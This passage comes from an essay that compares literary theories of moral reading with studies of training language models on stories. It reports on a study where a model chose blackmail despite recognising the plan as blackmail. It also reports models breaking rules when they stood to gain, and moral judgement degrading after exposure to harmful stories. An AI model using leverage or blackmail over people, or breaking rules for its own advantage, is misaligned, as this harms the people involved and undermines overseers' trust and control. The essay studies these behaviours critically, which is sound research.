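In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this partly by training a model on additional texts. Some discussed Claude's constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and others were stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large mixture of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. That result does not show how much the stories contributed, but stories alone also reduced misconduct in a smaller experiment. In another experiment,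 the researchers added about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows what they call good mental health, for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Rates of blackmail and similar misconduct fell to between about one-third and three-quarters of what they were without those stories.

The stories were not about blackmail, so the model was not just copying a plot. The training changed which action the model took once it had the facts, but did not teach it to notice anything new. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail, which already included the acknowledgment that its plan "could be considered blackmail". Like Madame Merle, the model had identified the wrong and went ahead, so the change after training is evidence about disposition.

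The researchers suspect that a model can treat the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and then behave as AIs usually do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the assistant in the story had some other name. If the researchers are right, kinder stories would work by changing the character the model takes on. This is closer to Booth's idea of building a character by faking one than to anything in Nussbaum. But Booth's readers can ask afterwards whether they want to be like the character they tried on, whereas Anthropic chose Claude's character in advance.

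We cannot conclude anything about James's novels from these results. Language models wrote the stories to order, and the stories explain what the AI is thinking and why it acts well. They resemble the moral tales that Victorian children received as prizes more than *The Golden Bowl*. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which part of the stories produced the effect, and they say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

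Another of their experiments bears more directly on carry-over. They trained a model on conversations in which a user could get what they want by breaking a rule, and the assistant gives careful advice. The model then behaved much better when it was the one with something to gain, somewhat like a reader who laughs at John Dashwood's selfishness and then acts more generously herself. These conversations worked as well as a collection 28 times as large made up of cases resembling the test. But the advice was explicit, and Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19 times as high. The improvement seems to have depended on what the answers said, so it does not support Nussbaum's claim about form.

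### Bad company in the prompt

If stories can improve a model's moral judgement, they might also make it worse. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard set of moral questions, once on their own and once after a series of unpleasant stories. Of the stories, 100 were adapted from real murder cases and 200 were about everyday wrongs such as deceit and invasion of privacy. They report that accuracy fell by an average of 12 to 31 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, went from 60 per cent correct to 49 after the murder stories. Stories told in the first person lowered accuracy more than the same events told in the third person. Booth might have predicted this for human readers, since a first-person narrator is harder to keep at a distance.

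However, one model hardly changed, and a few did slightly better after some kinds of story. Yu and colleagues compared the stories with no stories, so some of the damage may have come from adding a lot of irrelevant text, whatever its content. Shaw and colleagues avoided this problem by including neutral texts. There is some evidence that content mattered, because stories about the mistreatment of vulnerable people did most harm to answers about vulnerable people. But a comparison with equally long stories about gardening would have been more convincing.

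The parallel with Booth's worry about long immersion in one kind of story is also limited because the models in this experiment had the stories in front of them only while they answered, and the stories did not change the models themselves. The experiment is closer to Booth's question about who readers are while they read, except that a reader who dislikes a book can stop reading it and the models could not.

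### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained the same model with and without literary novels and tested both versions on cases without cues. That experiment would show whether the kind of novels Nussbaum recommends can teach a model to notice what matters.

Roland and So's design could be adapted to test whether novels train moral attention in a language model. Researchers would train several copies of a more capable model on the same general text, plus a portion that differed for each copy. One copy would get literary novels, another the same number of words of thrillers, and another memoirs and letters, which are also about people but not arranged by a novelist. The thrillers would serve the same purpose as in the year-long study of human readers. If the memoirs and letters worked as well as the literary novels, the benefit would come from reading about people in detail, whether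 real or invented.

Roland and So used 500 million words of fiction, equivalent to more than two thousand novels the length of *The Golden Bowl*, and there may not be that many novels that Nussbaum would accept. Kutasov and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with far less text. Their 12,000 stories contain about as many words as a hundred long novels, but they started with a model that had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, almost certainly including James. If further training on James made no difference to such a model, researchers couldn't tell whether novels teach nothing or the model had already learned what they teach. Training a model from scratch avoids this problem, provided that the researchers also remove the study guides and critical essays that explain what the novels' readers are supposed to notice.

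The test would need to give the model much less help than existing ones do. Researchers might give each copy a complete record of a three-hour party, including who stood where and what everyone said about the traffic, and ask it to draft the host's thank-you notes. The request would not mention morality. They would then check whether the draft to Ruth, or any question the model asked before writing it, showed that it had noticed the coat and the change of subject. To score the answers, they would again need a private account, this time from Ruth.

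The test would also need parties at which a guest kept her coat on because she was cold. A model that always took a coat kept on as a sign of hidden grief would do very well on Ruth's party, but it would be no more perceptive than a model that never did. The copy trained on novels might be especially likely to make this mistake, because when a novelist mentions that a woman has kept her coat on, something is usually wrong.
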